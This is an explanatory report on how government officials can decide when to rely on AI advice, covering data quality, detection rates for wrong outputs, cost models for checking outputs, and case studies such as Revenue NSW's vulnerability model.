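# When Officials Can Rely on AI Advice: Data Quality, Checking Outputs and Staged Adoption in Government

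## What it means to rely on AI advice conditionally

In government, decision support means software that gives an official a score, label, summary or answer but leaves the decision, and responsibility for it, with the official. Some of these tools are statistical models that a department built or bought for one purpose. Others run on large language models, the general text-producing systems behind products such as ChatGPT. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), a survey of public-sector workers in several countries, reports that ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini now dominate use, and that workers have mostly adopted them on their own initiative. It is hard for both officials and their employers to know when the output is good enough to act on.

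Suppose a benefits claimant has moved in with a partner and wants to know whether his housing payment continues. His caseworker types the facts into her department's chatbot, which replies briefly that the payment continues unchanged and links to a paragraph of guidance. She could be justified in acting on this answer if, for example, she opened the paragraph and saw that it was current and covered this claimant, or if she knew that the department had tried the chatbot on a few hundred questions about changes of household and that nearly all the answers were right. The answer's fluency gives her very little reason to rely on it. Never having caught the chatbot in a mistake doesn't help much either, since she may never have looked for one.

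Conditional trust means being willing to rely on a tool only if stated conditions hold, such as sound data, outputs that staff can check, and prior testing. Lawyers in the United States already work under a similar arrangement. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of the AI rules that govern New York's courts, describes a 2024 American Bar Association ethics opinion that lets lawyers check a tool's work less closely when earlier testing gives a "reasonable basis for relying on its results".

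### How different tools go wrong

A risk score estimates the chance of a later event, such as a child known to welfare services coming to harm. A single case seldom shows that a score is wrong. If the tool gives a child a 20 per cent risk and the child comes to no harm, the score may still have been sound. The error becomes visible only across many children with that score, if far more or far fewer than 20 in 100 come to harm. Staff can also misread an accurate score, for example by treating a prediction of further reports to the service as a prediction of harm.

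A classifier puts a case or document into a category. For example, it might sort job seekers by whether they need extra support. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) summarises an interview study in which researchers discussed this kind of assessment with Swedish public-sector professionals. The classifier can miss someone who needs support, or it can assign support to someone who doesn't need it, leaving less for those who do.

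Summaries of long files are harder to judge. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study of child welfare in Canada, reports that researchers have begun to explore text analysis of caseworkers' notes because the notes hold context that structured records lack. Writing about legal drafting, Williams distinguishes errors of commission, which a reader can check against the record, from errors of omission, which leave no trace in the text. Similarly, a caseworker can check the file for a home visit that a summary invented, but if the summary leaves out the one note that mentions a disability, she will find out only by reading the file herself, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

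Question answering can fail in all these ways and can also produce hallucinations. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) defines these as plausible output that is unfaithful to the relevant source, policy, evidence or decision context. Decision context matters in benefits work, where an answer may state a rule correctly but apply it to a claimant it does not cover. Williams cites research in which general-purpose models answered 58–82% of case-law queries incorrectly, and a study in which 17–33% of answers from commercial legal research tools were incorrect or unsupported. Those figures describe particular tools at single points in time (the second study was out by 2024), so they are a poor guide to how often a benefits chatbot hallucinates today.

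### Trust, reliance and calibration

The terms for these problems come from cockpits, ships and factories, where people worked with imperfect automation long before chatbots. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) defined use as an operator choosing to turn automation on or off. Misuse was relying on it too much, which leads to poor monitoring and skewed decisions. Disuse was neglecting automation that could have helped, commonly because of false alarms. Abuse was designers and managers automating a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. Abuse can cause both misuse and disuse. For example, a manager who installs a chatbot and halves the time for each claim makes misuse likely, whatever the caseworkers think of the tool.

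Seven years later, Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) reviewed how trust contributes to misuse and disuse. In one case of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In a case of disuse, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so undermined their benefits. Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability, where the agent may be a person or a machine. Reliance is a behaviour, such as a caseworker acting on an AI system's answer.

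They borrow a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs about the tool shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes an act if circumstances allow. Often they don't. An operator may trust a system but lack the time to engage it. Someone with little trust may rely on a tool anyway, because people also use systems to save time or reduce their workload, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), which draws on interviews and think-aloud sessions with students, reports this combination of low trust in AI answers and high reliance on them. Caseworkers are not students, but a caseworker with a long queue has at least as much reason to behave this way.

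Trust is calibrated when it matches what the tool can do on the task at hand. Lee and See call too much trust overtrust and too little distrust. They also describe resolution, which is how much trust changes when capability does. A caseworker has poor resolution if she trusts a tool that is right 70 times in 100 about as much as one that is right 95 times. Functional specificity means that trust attaches to particular functions, so she might accept a chatbot's answers on housing but doubt them on disability. Temporal specificity means that trust adjusts over time, for instance after the rules change or the supplier updates the model. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) similarly ties trust to a "contract", a stated thing that the system can be expected to do. On this account, trust that a system will fulfil a particular contract can be right or wrong, but there is no single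 answer to whether trust in the system as a whole is warranted.

Overreliance is accepting wrong outputs, and underreliance is rejecting correct ones. Automation bias, a narrower term than overreliance, is the tendency to follow automated advice despite signs that it is wrong. If the chatbot's answer is wrong but nothing in the file conflicts with it, the caseworker who accepts it has overrelied without showing automation bias. If she accepts the answer even though a letter in the file contradicts it, automation bias is a fair description. The remedies differ because reading the file more carefully would help her only when it contains evidence that the answer is wrong.

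### Two rates

A caseworker can have well-calibrated trust in a chatbot and still handle individual answers badly. She may correctly believe that it is right nine times in ten but be unable to tell which answers are wrong. Appropriate reliance means accepting each output that is right and rejecting each one that is wrong. Williams measures it for a given tool and task by how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output, which is the detection rate. Both rates require a reference answer for each output, usually set by experts.

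Suppose the chatbot gives 100 answers, of which experts judge 90 right and 10 wrong. Four imaginary reviewers might treat them as follows.

| Reviewer | Right answers accepted (of 90) | Wrong answers caught (of 10) | Wrong answers acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 90 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 10 |
| Rejects everything | 0 (0%) | 10 (100%) | 0 |
| Accepts nine in ten at random | 81 (90%) | 1 (10%) | 9 |
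| Discriminates | 81 (90%) | 8 (80%) | 2 |

The reviewer who accepts everything makes 90 correct decisions, the same number as the chatbot alone. The one who rejects everything has a perfect detection rate but gets no benefit from the tool, because she works out all 100 cases herself and the results depend entirely on her own accuracy. The discriminating reviewer rejects 17 answers, eight of them wrong and nine right, and works those cases out herself. If she gets all 17 right, 98 of the 100 decisions are correct. If she gets only 12 right, 93 are correct, a small improvement over the chatbot alone for the effort involved.

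One rate is never enough to judge a reviewer. The random reviewer accepts right answers exactly as often as the discriminating reviewer does, and only the detection rate distinguishes them. She also agrees with the chatbot 90 per cent of the time overall, as does an ideal reviewer who accepts the 90 right answers and refuses the 10 wrong ones. A department that logs only how often staff follow the tool could not tell the random reviewer from the ideal one. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and found that eight reported agreement figures of this kind. They point out that such figures do not capture whether the reliance was appropriate. They criticise trust scores for the same reason, since a user can express high trust in a system without showing any ability to tell good advice from bad.

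The two rates also don't show whether someone who accepts a right answer judged it well or already held the same view, a limitation Raees and Papangelis take from earlier work by Schemmer and colleagues. Recording the person's own decision before showing the advice avoids this problem. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes the two cases that are then informative. If the person starts out wrong and the advice is right, she either switches or wrongly keeps her answer. If she starts out right and the advice is wrong, she either keeps her answer or abandons a correct decision.

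The scheme also fits some tools better than others. A risk score needs a cut-off before anyone can accept or reject it, and a summary may be right in nine sentences and wrong in the tenth. A department must first decide what counts as an error in such outputs.

### Why data, checking and testing keep coming up

Write *p* for the share of outputs that are right and *d* for the detection rate. The share of all outputs that are wrong and that staff nevertheless act on is then

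(1 − *p*) × (1 − *d*).

For the discriminating reviewer, this is 0.10 × 0.20, or 2 in 100. The conditions people place on trusting a tool concern one or the other of these quantities.

Data quality affects *p*. A chatbot that draws on last year's guidance will reproduce last year's rule, and a score built on faulty records will carry the faults into new cases. Bad data therefore limit how high *p* can be, however capable the model is. Good data do not guarantee a right answer, since a language model can misstate a correct source.

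Checking affects *d*, and it takes more than doubt. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish scepticism (recognising that a response may need checking), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (letting it affect the decision). People can be sceptical and never verify, or verify and miss the error. In the research that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, features that made checking easier, such as source citations, had more dependable effects. The link under the caseworker's answer is therefore useful, provided that the linked passage would reveal a mistake, but it will not reveal an exception in another document.

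A department has to run tests to learn the values of *p* and *d*. A caseworker cannot observe either one in her daily work, and a rule requiring careful checks does not supply them. Williams cites an American case, *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, in which a law firm had a written policy requiring independent verification of AI output, but a lawyer still filed documents containing hallucinations. Nobody had established how much checking that tool needed on that task. A change in *p* may also affect *d*. Parasuraman and Riley list the reliability of automation among the factors that affect how well people monitor it, so an improved tool might well leave staff less watchful. If *p* rises from 0.90 to 0.95 while *d* drops from 0.80 to 0.40, the wrong answers that staff act on rise from 2 in 100 to 3. This is a reason to test the tool and its users together, and to start with few enough cases that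 a bad result does limited damage. The formula does not account for how serious each error is, so a department has to assess that separately.

### Whether "trust" is the right word

Some critics would stop using the word "trust" for AI altogether. Bryson (2018), in *AI & Global Governance*, argues that nobody should need to trust an AI system, because "we can know how likely it is to perform the task assigned". She thinks we also need to be able to hold the people behind the system to account. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues on philosophical grounds that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it in the full sense. They can have confidence in an AI system, believe it competent and be vulnerable to what it does, but full trust also involves the possibility of betrayal and a belief about the other party's motives, and a machine has no goodwill or commitments. Ryan thinks talk of trustworthy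 AI does harm because it diverts responsibility from those who develop and use it.

Philosophers have objected that people do speak of trusting objects. *Trustworthy AI* (2024) observes, in a reply to critics, that we say we trust a well-maintained car and distrust the neighbour's run-down one, and anyone who holds that all such talk is mistaken needs to explain why. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) suggests that people rely on the technology and trust its supplier, a distinction that suits government better. The caseworker can trust, in Ryan's demanding sense, whoever tested the chatbot, because those people have duties and can let her down.

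Bryson seems right about what justifies acting on an output. Feeling trust in the chatbot adds nothing to the case for following it, and the New York rules that Williams studied require verification without invoking trust. But a department also has to predict what its staff will do, and that depends partly on their attitudes. If testing shows that the chatbot is right 97 times in 100 and the caseworker still distrusts it, she will redo every answer by hand, and the department will be no better off than with the reviewer who rejects everything.

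It is less clear how strongly attitudes drive behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of .425 between participants' scores on a trust questionnaire and their tendency to follow the AI's recommendation, with trust scores accounting for about 18 per cent of the variation. However, it also reports negative correlations within its separate experimental conditions, which are hard to reconcile with the overall figure. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment with conversational AI, trust in the system's competence was the only dimension of trust that predicted reliance, and it was a weaker predictor (a coefficient of .209) than the view participants held before the conversation (.479). This is consistent with *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025), which predicts that public-sector caseworkers will put their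 own expertise before a tool's output. It adds that caseworkers' liability for decisions made with AI is unclear, which gives a careful caseworker some reason to redo the chatbot's work however well it did in testing.

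## What officials and citizens say their trust depends on

A caseworker who redoes the chatbot's answers because she might be blamed for them would probably rely on it more if her department settled who is responsible for its mistakes. Policymakers worry about accountability too. For a master's dissertation at the University of Malta, *The perceptions of policymakers on the use of Artificial Intelligence*, Caruana (2025) interviewed nine Maltese policymakers about the benefits and challenges of using AI to make policy. They expected gains in efficiency but were cautious about transparency, accountability, excessive dependence on technology and a shrinking role for human judgement. Caruana sorted the interviews into six themes, none of them specifically about data quality or testing. The evidence is light, because nine interviews can show that a worry exists but not how common it is, and people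 who write policy may want different things from people who decide claims.

### An Australian tool that won acceptance

*How to Demonstrate Trustworthy Use of AI in Public Services* (Smith, Gillespie and colleagues, 2026) studies officials who had to win acceptance for a real AI tool at Revenue NSW, the department that collects taxes and fines for the Australian state of New South Wales. The researchers interviewed the tool's developers, project leads, executives, the responsible minister and outside regulators, and compared their accounts with documents. They chose the case because central government agencies had presented it as an example of trustworthy AI.

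Revenue NSW can take overdue debts straight from a debtor's bank account, a practice called garnisheeing. After the department automated this, the number of transactions rose from 6,905 in 2010 to 1.6 million in 2018, although only 2 per cent of the orders succeeded. The software was not designed to account for debtors' hardship, and complaints surged. After an inquiry, the state Ombudsman concluded that removing all human judgement from the process was unlawful.

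In 2018 the department introduced a machine-learning model that compares each debtor with people known to be vulnerable, using more than 20 attributes such as age, address, amount owed and history of imprisonment. The model takes likely matches off the garnishee list. A caseworker then contacts each of them and decides whether to offer an alternative to payment, such as drug rehabilitation or an education programme.

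Smith and colleagues identify six approaches that supported trust in this tool:

- a purpose that served customers
- "radical honesty" with stakeholders about the tool's weaknesses
- a design team that mixed caseworkers, lawyers and data scientists
- rigorous testing and monitoring
- human discretion over decisions
- a firm footing in law and governance

In testing, developers looked for debtors on whom the model, the older rules-based system and experienced staff disagreed, asked the staff why, and used the answers to improve the model. They left people out of the training data if the department knew too little about them, for example because they had only a single recent fine. They trained the model on two-thirds of the data and tested it on the rest. Once the tool was live, the department used a fixed version day to day while a second version kept learning in the background, and switched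 to the second only when it was more accurate and still explainable enough.

According to the Ombudsman, accuracy eventually reached 96 per cent. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing the mix of cases it was measured on. The department had identified about 46,000 vulnerable people among more than 3 million customers, so a model that flagged nobody would be correct for about 98 per cent of customers.

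Smith and colleagues also argue that the design was fail-safe because neither kind of error could disadvantage a customer. This seems too strong. If the model wrongly flags someone as vulnerable, the department only fails to collect a debt. But if it misses someone who is vulnerable, that person can still lose money from her account. The tool has not protected her, although she is no worse off than under the old system.

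One leader said that being open about problems lowered officials' trust at first and raised it later. Some staff welcomed automation, while others feared for their jobs, and one manager held fortnightly sessions where staff could ask questions about it. Staff were also told that they could overrule the model whenever they disagreed with it, which one interviewee said "normally settles people's nerves".

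Complaints about garnisheeing fell by 87 per cent after the department began using the model, and the Ombudsman credited the model. However, the department had also begun protecting a minimum bank balance in 2016 and added human oversight in 2019, and either change could account for part of the fall. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure public trust directly.

They contrast the case with Robodebt, a federal scheme that sent welfare recipients automated debt notices, some of them wrong, and lost the public's trust. Robodebt differed from the Revenue NSW tool in its purpose, openness, design and legality, so the comparison cannot show which of the six approaches mattered most. It does show that staff may lack the discretion their leaders claim they have. Robodebt's leaders said that staff could exercise judgement, but staff had instructions to accept the algorithm's calculations.

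### People who build the tools and people they affect

Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making*, interviewed seven practitioners who develop or manage AI tools and seven people who had been subject to an AI-assisted decision. The practitioners worked in Europe and Oceania, and the other seven lived in Europe. Five of those seven had applied for jobs, one for a loan and one for access to services, so their answers apply only partly to government. The interviewers asked both groups "How would you define Human-AI trust in your own words?" They also asked the practitioners how they tried to establish trust, and the others whether they had ever trusted AI too much or too little.

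The interviewees described three prerequisites for trust: a person expects the AI to help, something is at risk, and the task is complex. The first two are already part of Lee and See's definition. Two practitioners explained a complex task as one where a person cannot judge the quality of the AI's recommendation. On this view, people fall back on trust when they cannot check. All three prerequisites could be met even if the tool were unreliable, so trust is a poor substitute for checking.

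When asked what would strengthen their trust, the interviewees talked more about people than about technical features, mentioning the team that built the system, the people who use it to make decisions, and other users' experience. The closest the interviewees came to discussing prior testing was certification, which eight of the fourteen said affects trust. But five of the decision subjects cared about who issued the certificate, and one of them doubted that it would help if something went wrong.

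Several practitioners thought that explaining a recommendation would help people judge it, though others doubted this. The decision subjects who discussed explanations were sceptical, and one said that anyone with time to study them could have made the decision without the AI. Practitioners also valued openness about how the team works and prepares its data, which none of the decision subjects mentioned when discussing trust. Some decision subjects wanted a chance to argue back. One loan applicant wanted to "negotiate" with the system and point out things it had missed.

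Human involvement in AI decisions did not reassure everyone. One job applicant said they would trust a decision made entirely by a machine or entirely by a person, but not a mixture, because nobody could tell who was responsible for what. A department that promises human oversight may have to explain what the human does.

### What citizens expect

The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports a 2025 survey of people across its member countries, most of them wealthy democracies. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how confident they were that government agencies would achieve six outcomes if they used AI in future, and a score of 6 or more counted as confident. On average, 43 per cent were confident of services better tailored to individual needs and 42 per cent of lower costs. Fewer were confident of human oversight of critical decisions (37 per cent), fair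 treatment (35), transparency about where and how agencies use AI (34) and protection of personal information (32). Some 35 per cent were not confident of any of the six.

These answers show what people expect, not necessarily what their acceptance depends on. Someone may doubt that an agency will keep her data safe and still accept its tool. The OECD also looked for attitudes associated with optimism about government AI. People who thought their government was likely to regulate new technologies well were confident of 0.75 more of the six outcomes, on average, than otherwise similar people. The difference was 0.25 for people who thought agencies were likely to use personal data only for legitimate purposes, and 0.39 for those who expected their country to cut greenhouse gas emissions. Cutting emissions has little to do with AI, so the survey answers probably partly reflect general faith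 in government.

An experiment can come closer to showing cause and effect. For *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) recruited 1,198 people in the United Kingdom from an online panel, balanced by age, sex and political affiliation. Each person read three short descriptions, covering tax administration, welfare applications and bail decisions, for a total of 3,594 evaluations. Each description came in one of five versions, chosen at random. The first described human officials doing the work, and the second described AI doing it with clear benefits, such as faster decisions. The other three described the same benefits but added a problem: the state could no longer manage without the AI (dependency), people could hardly challenge its decisions (contestability), or nobody could tell how it reached them (assessability).

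Participants then rated statements from 1 to 7. Two statements measured trust, including "you can trust the government to make quick and good decisions", and two measured loss of control, including "decisions that affect my life are made by anonymous forces beyond my control".

| Version | Trust in government | Sense of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| Human officials | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits | 3.71 | 4.50 |
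| Benefits, but dependency | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| Benefits, but hard to contest | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| Benefits, but hard to assess | 2.66 | 5.43 |

The favourable description of AI raised people's trust but still left them feeling less in control. Each of the three problems lowered trust below the level for human officials. The result is less clear for welfare alone, where the version that was hard to contest lowered trust by only 0.20 points compared with human officials, which could be chance. Trust was still far lower for that version than for the one that described only AI's benefits.

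The experiment shows that bad news about AI lowers trust, but it is weaker evidence about contestability or assessability specifically. The welfare text about contesting decisions also mentioned staff cuts and overwhelmed officials who approved most decisions without meaningful review. The text about assessing decisions included a developer who refused to disclose its data and accusations of bias against single parents and minorities. The three problems had nearly the same effect, and participants may have been reacting more to an alarming story than to the specific flaw. Wuttke and colleagues also did not test a version in which people could easily contest or assess the AI's decisions, so the results do not show how much people would trust the AI if there were a working appeals process.

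### Whether exposure builds acceptance

People may not come to trust government use of AI just because they get used to it. In the OECD survey, about three in ten of those who felt able to explain AI to others were confident of five or six outcomes, against about one in ten of those least familiar with the term. But people who already like AI may be the ones who learn about it, and knowing the term is different from having dealt with a government tool. Estonia launched an AI assistant for public services in 2022, and it is still among the countries where more than 40 per cent of people have low confidence in government use of AI.

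The kind of information people get about AI seems to matter at least as much as the amount. Participants who read about both benefits and problems were less trusting than those who read only about benefits, and between 66 and 71 per cent of the first group wanted the state to use less AI. The descriptions were hypothetical, and years of using a good service could well have a different effect. Still, none of this evidence supports the belief that exposure alone is enough to build trust, and the OECD itself accepts that greater awareness could make people see more risk.

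### Which conditions come up most

The table counts how many of the five studies contain each condition, whether the participants raised it or the researchers did.

| Condition | Studies (of 5) | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 3 | OECD (privacy only); Smith and colleagues; Vereschak and colleagues (practitioners only) |
| Checking outputs | 3 | Smith and colleagues; Wuttke and colleagues; Vereschak and colleagues |
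| Testing | 2 | Smith and colleagues; Vereschak and colleagues (as certification) |
| Openness about the use of AI | 5 | All five |
| Human discretion | 4 | All except Vereschak and colleagues, where one interviewee objected to mixed decisions |
| Contestability | 3 | Smith and colleagues; Wuttke and colleagues; Vereschak and colleagues |
| Accountability | 3 | Caruana; Smith and colleagues; Vereschak and colleagues |

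People may consider testing important even though it comes last. The OECD and Wuttke and colleagues chose the conditions their respondents saw, and neither included prior testing. The OECD survey's question about data covered unauthorised access and misuse, so respondents could not say that they worried about wrong or outdated records. Citizens can rarely inspect a tool, so it also makes sense that they ask for a person who can overrule it and somewhere to appeal. The officials at Revenue NSW, who had to defend their tool to a minister and an Ombudsman, talked about testing at length.

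Officials may rely on a tool poorly even when it meets all of these conditions, because people's stated trust can differ from their behaviour. The students, for example, distrusted AI answers but relied on them heavily. The fall in complaints at Revenue NSW also does not show whether caseworkers relied on the model well, because it does not measure how often they caught the model's mistakes or overruled it when it was right.

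## Deciding how reliable the output must be

Whether a chatbot that is right 92 times in 100 is good enough depends on what happens in the other eight cases. A claimant who is given the wrong opening hours for the benefits office wastes a trip, but he may lose his home if the chatbot leads a caseworker to stop his housing payment. A department should therefore decide how reliable the output must be separately for each kind of decision, and before it sees any test results, because afterwards people will be tempted to accept whatever reliability the tool achieved.

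### Three options and what they cost

A caseworker can accept the output, check it first, or decide unaided. One way to choose is to compare the average cost of each option, counting staff time and harm to claimants in the same unit, such as pounds. Earlier, *p* was the share of outputs that were right, but from here on it is the chance that the output is wrong. *L* is the harm of a wrong decision, *c* is the cost of a check and *d* is its detection rate. Deciding a case unaided costs *u*, and the caseworker gets a share *q* of those cases wrong.

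| Option | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Accept the output | *pL* |
| Check it first | *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L* |
| Decide unaided | *u* + *qL* |

If an output is wrong with probability *p*, an uncaught error causes harm *L*, and a check catches an error with probability *d*, then checking cuts the expected harm from *pL* to *p*(1 − *d*)*L*, a saving of *pdL*. Each check costs *c*, so checking is better than accepting the output unchecked when *pdL* is greater than *c*.

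Suppose the chatbot is wrong 8 per cent of the time. A check costs 12 and catches 60 per cent of wrong outputs. Doing the work without the chatbot costs 35 and goes wrong 5 per cent of the time.

| Harm of a wrong decision | Detection rate | Accept | Check | Unaided | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6 | 8 | 15.2 | 40 | Accept |
| 500 | 0.6 | 40 | 28 | 60 | Check |
| 5,000 | 0.6 | 400 | 172 | 285 | Check |
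| 5,000 | 0.2 | 400 | 332 | 285 | Unaided |

If checks catch 60 per cent of wrong outputs, checking becomes cheaper than accepting outputs unchecked once the harm exceeds 250. Unaided work is never cheapest, however high the stakes, because only 3.2 per cent of checked outputs are wrong and a check takes less time than doing the work. But if checks catch only 20 per cent of wrong outputs, 6.4 per cent of checked outputs are wrong, and unaided work becomes cheapest once the harm exceeds about 1,640. When the stakes are high, a department that only has someone glance over the output may therefore do worse than if it had no tool.

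Under the same rule and costs, staff can skip the check only if the chatbot is right at least 80 per cent of the time when a wrong decision does 100 of harm, 96 per cent when it does 500, and 99.6 per cent when it does 5,000.

Testing will often give a department only rough figures for *p* and *d*, but these may be enough. At a harm of 5,000, checking beats unaided work as long as the detection rate is above about 0.32, so the choice is the same whether the true rate is 0.5 or 0.7.

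Staff need not treat all outputs alike either. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026), a mathematical paper on verifying AI reasoning, considers a system that uses the score from a weak check to decide whether to accept an answer, reject it or run a stronger check. It proves that the best policy has two cut-offs and uses the stronger check only for scores between them. The caseworker's choice has a similar structure. At a harm of 500, she should accept outputs with less than a 4 per cent chance of being wrong, check those between 4 and 24 per cent, and work out the rest herself.

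She needs an easy way to tell which outputs are risky, such as looking at whether the linked guidance mentions the claimant's circumstances. Suppose this test flags a third of the outputs as risky, and 20 per cent of those are wrong, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Checking only the flagged outputs and accepting the others costs an average of 24 per case, against 28 for checking everything.

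### What the formulas leave out

The formulas assume that an official who catches a wrong output can correct it at no further cost. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models the same three options without that assumption. A worker who catches an error redoes the task at the full cost of unaided work, and may still get it wrong. Checking is then better than accepting when *pd*[(1 − *q*)*L* − *u*] is greater than *c*. In the example, this raises the harm at which checking becomes worthwhile from 250 to 300. The change is modest because the official redoes only about 5 cases in 100.

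Checks can also do damage, because an official may replace a correct output with a wrong decision. At a harm of 500, checking is better than accepting by 12 per case, but that advantage disappears if the official overturns just under 3 in 100 of the correct outputs.

An average error rate can hide a higher rate for one group. If, for example, a tenth of claimants had irregular earnings and the chatbot was wrong for 35 per cent of them and 5 per cent of everyone else, it would still be wrong 8 per cent of the time overall. At a harm of 100, the formulas favour accepting its outputs for claimants as a whole, but checking has a lower total cost for people with irregular earnings (26 against 35). Even after checks, 14 per cent of them would get wrong decisions, almost three times the rate for everyone else. A department may have a duty to correct that difference even if the total cost goes up.

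Some rights are hard to value in money. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether an agency had to hold a hearing before it stopped a worker's disability benefits. The Court weighed the person's interest, the risk of error, the probable value of an extra safeguard and the burden on the government, which resemble *L*, *p*, *d* and *c*. It accepted that a safeguard's cost may at some point outweigh its benefit, but held that financial cost alone does not settle the matter and that a person facing serious loss must have notice of the case against them and a chance to answer it. A department can therefore use expected cost to help it choose only among lawful procedures.

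The Court decided against Eldridge, partly because a claimant who won on appeal would receive all the money owed to him. *L* depends heavily on whether an appeal can undo the harm. Suppose a wrongly stopped benefit does 5,000 of harm if nobody restores it and 1,000 if the claimant gets it back after a wait. If half of the people wrongly cut off win it back, the average harm is 3,000. Back payments do not undo all the harm done during the wait, which was then more than a year from losing benefits to a decision after a hearing. Justice Brennan pointed out in his dissent that Eldridge's home had gone into foreclosure, his family's furniture had been repossessed, and they were sleeping in one bed.

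Canada sorts decisions into four levels instead of putting a price on these harms. Under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, effects at the lowest level are reversible and brief, and those at the highest are irreversible and perpetual. The directive covers software that assists officials as well as software that replaces them. A human must make the final decision at the upper two levels, and the Treasury Board must approve any system at the highest level. Canada amended the directive in June 2025, partly to improve testing and monitoring, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

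Levels are easier to apply than a formula that needs a number for the harm of losing a home, but requiring a human to make the decision does not by itself raise *d*.

### Whose costs the official weighs

Officials may weigh effort and results differently from their department. In Huang and colleagues' model, workers choose the option that suits them best, given the effort it takes and what they personally gain or lose from the result. They may therefore skip checks that the institution would want, even if they know exactly how reliable the tool is.

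A more accurate chatbot can increase the total loss if it leads staff to stop checking its answers. Suppose a wrong decision does 500 of harm, but a caseworker weighs it at only 300 because her targets reward speed. Checking an answer takes effort equivalent to 12 and catches 60 per cent of errors. When the chatbot is wrong 8 per cent of the time, a check prevents 14.4 of expected harm by her weighting, so she checks. The total loss, counting the remaining harm and the effort of checking, is 28 per case. If the supplier cuts the error rate to 6 per cent, a check prevents only 10.8 by her weighting, so she stops. The total loss rises to 30, whereas it would have fallen to 24 if she had kept checking. She stops because of her targets, not because she has become complacent or misjudged the chatbot. The department could encourage her to check by allowing more time for it or giving credit for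 it in her targets. Huang and colleagues find that rewarding checks reduces the range of cases in which AI makes a worker's results worse, though the effect varies with the worker's ability.

To show how an employer might estimate these quantities, Huang and colleagues use records of one clinician who diagnosed 38 cases with and without AI. They counted a case as right only if all 14 diagnostic labels matched those of experts. The clinician was right in 44.7 per cent of cases alone and 39.5 per cent with the AI, and took about a third less time with it. The AI alone was right in 36.8 per cent. In their model, these figures imply a detection rate of 0.093. They present this as an illustration, not a test of their theory, and the estimate is fragile because the clinician with the AI got only one more case right than the AI alone.

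### Too much reliance or poor discrimination

If staff using a tool do worse than they could, the department needs to know why. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual definition of appropriate reliance, accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones, does not distinguish between two problems. Staff may follow the tool too often or too seldom overall, or they may follow it about as often as they should but in the wrong cases.

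Their measure requires the official's own answer from before she saw the tool's. Her reliance level is how often she goes with the tool when the two answers differ. Guo and colleagues then compare her results with three scores:

- the baseline, which is the better of two fixed policies, always following the tool or always following the human
- the benchmark, which is the best score anyone could expect by choosing between the two answers case by case, given the information available
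- the best score anyone could expect while following the tool exactly as often as she did

Reliance loss is the gap between the second score and the third, and discrimination loss is the gap between the third and her actual score. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline, which is the most that combining human and tool could add.

A caseworker and a chatbot each judge the same 100 yes-or-no claims. They agree on 70 and are right each time. On the other 30 they disagree, and the chatbot is right on 20 and the caseworker on 10. Always following the chatbot gives 90 right decisions, which is the baseline. If the files contain enough evidence to settle every disagreement, the benchmark is 100. Ruth and Owen both start with these answers but handle the disagreements differently.

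| | Ruth | Owen |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the chatbot when it is right (of 20) | 20 | 15 |
| Follows the chatbot when it is wrong (of 10) | 8 | 5 |
| Right decisions (of 100) | 92 | 90 |
| Best possible at the same reliance level | 92 | 100 |
| Reliance loss | 0.8 | 0 |
| Discrimination loss | 0 | 1.0 |

Ruth follows the chatbot too often, but she could not have done better while following it that often. Telling her how often it is wrong might be enough. Owen follows it in exactly the right number of cases but does no better than if he followed it every time. He needs help seeing which answers are wrong, which a general warning about the chatbot would not give him.

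Guo and colleagues applied the measure to data from three earlier experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues had participants answer law school admission questions with AI advice and explanations. They suspected that the explanations had not helped because they made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues agreed that people relied on the AI more than was ideal, but found that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. In another experiment, participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who made a prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss.

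The results depend on how well researchers can estimate the benchmark. Guo and colleagues' main analysis used an estimate they describe as an upper bound, which can make the available improvement look larger than it is. They say a more cautious estimate supported the same conclusions. The measure also assumes a choice between two answers, so it would need adapting for summaries. It is especially useful to a department because it can score decisions by their consequences. Two caseworkers who each follow one wrong output would get different scores if one mistake delayed a letter and the other stopped a payment.

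### Comparing the tool with the staff who use it

Whether an error rate of 8 per cent is acceptable depends partly on how often staff make mistakes. In one experiment, caseworkers working unaided were right only 49 per cent of the time. A department that demands near-perfect output from a chatbot without knowing how accurate its staff are may be holding the chatbot to a standard that the department's own decisions have never met.

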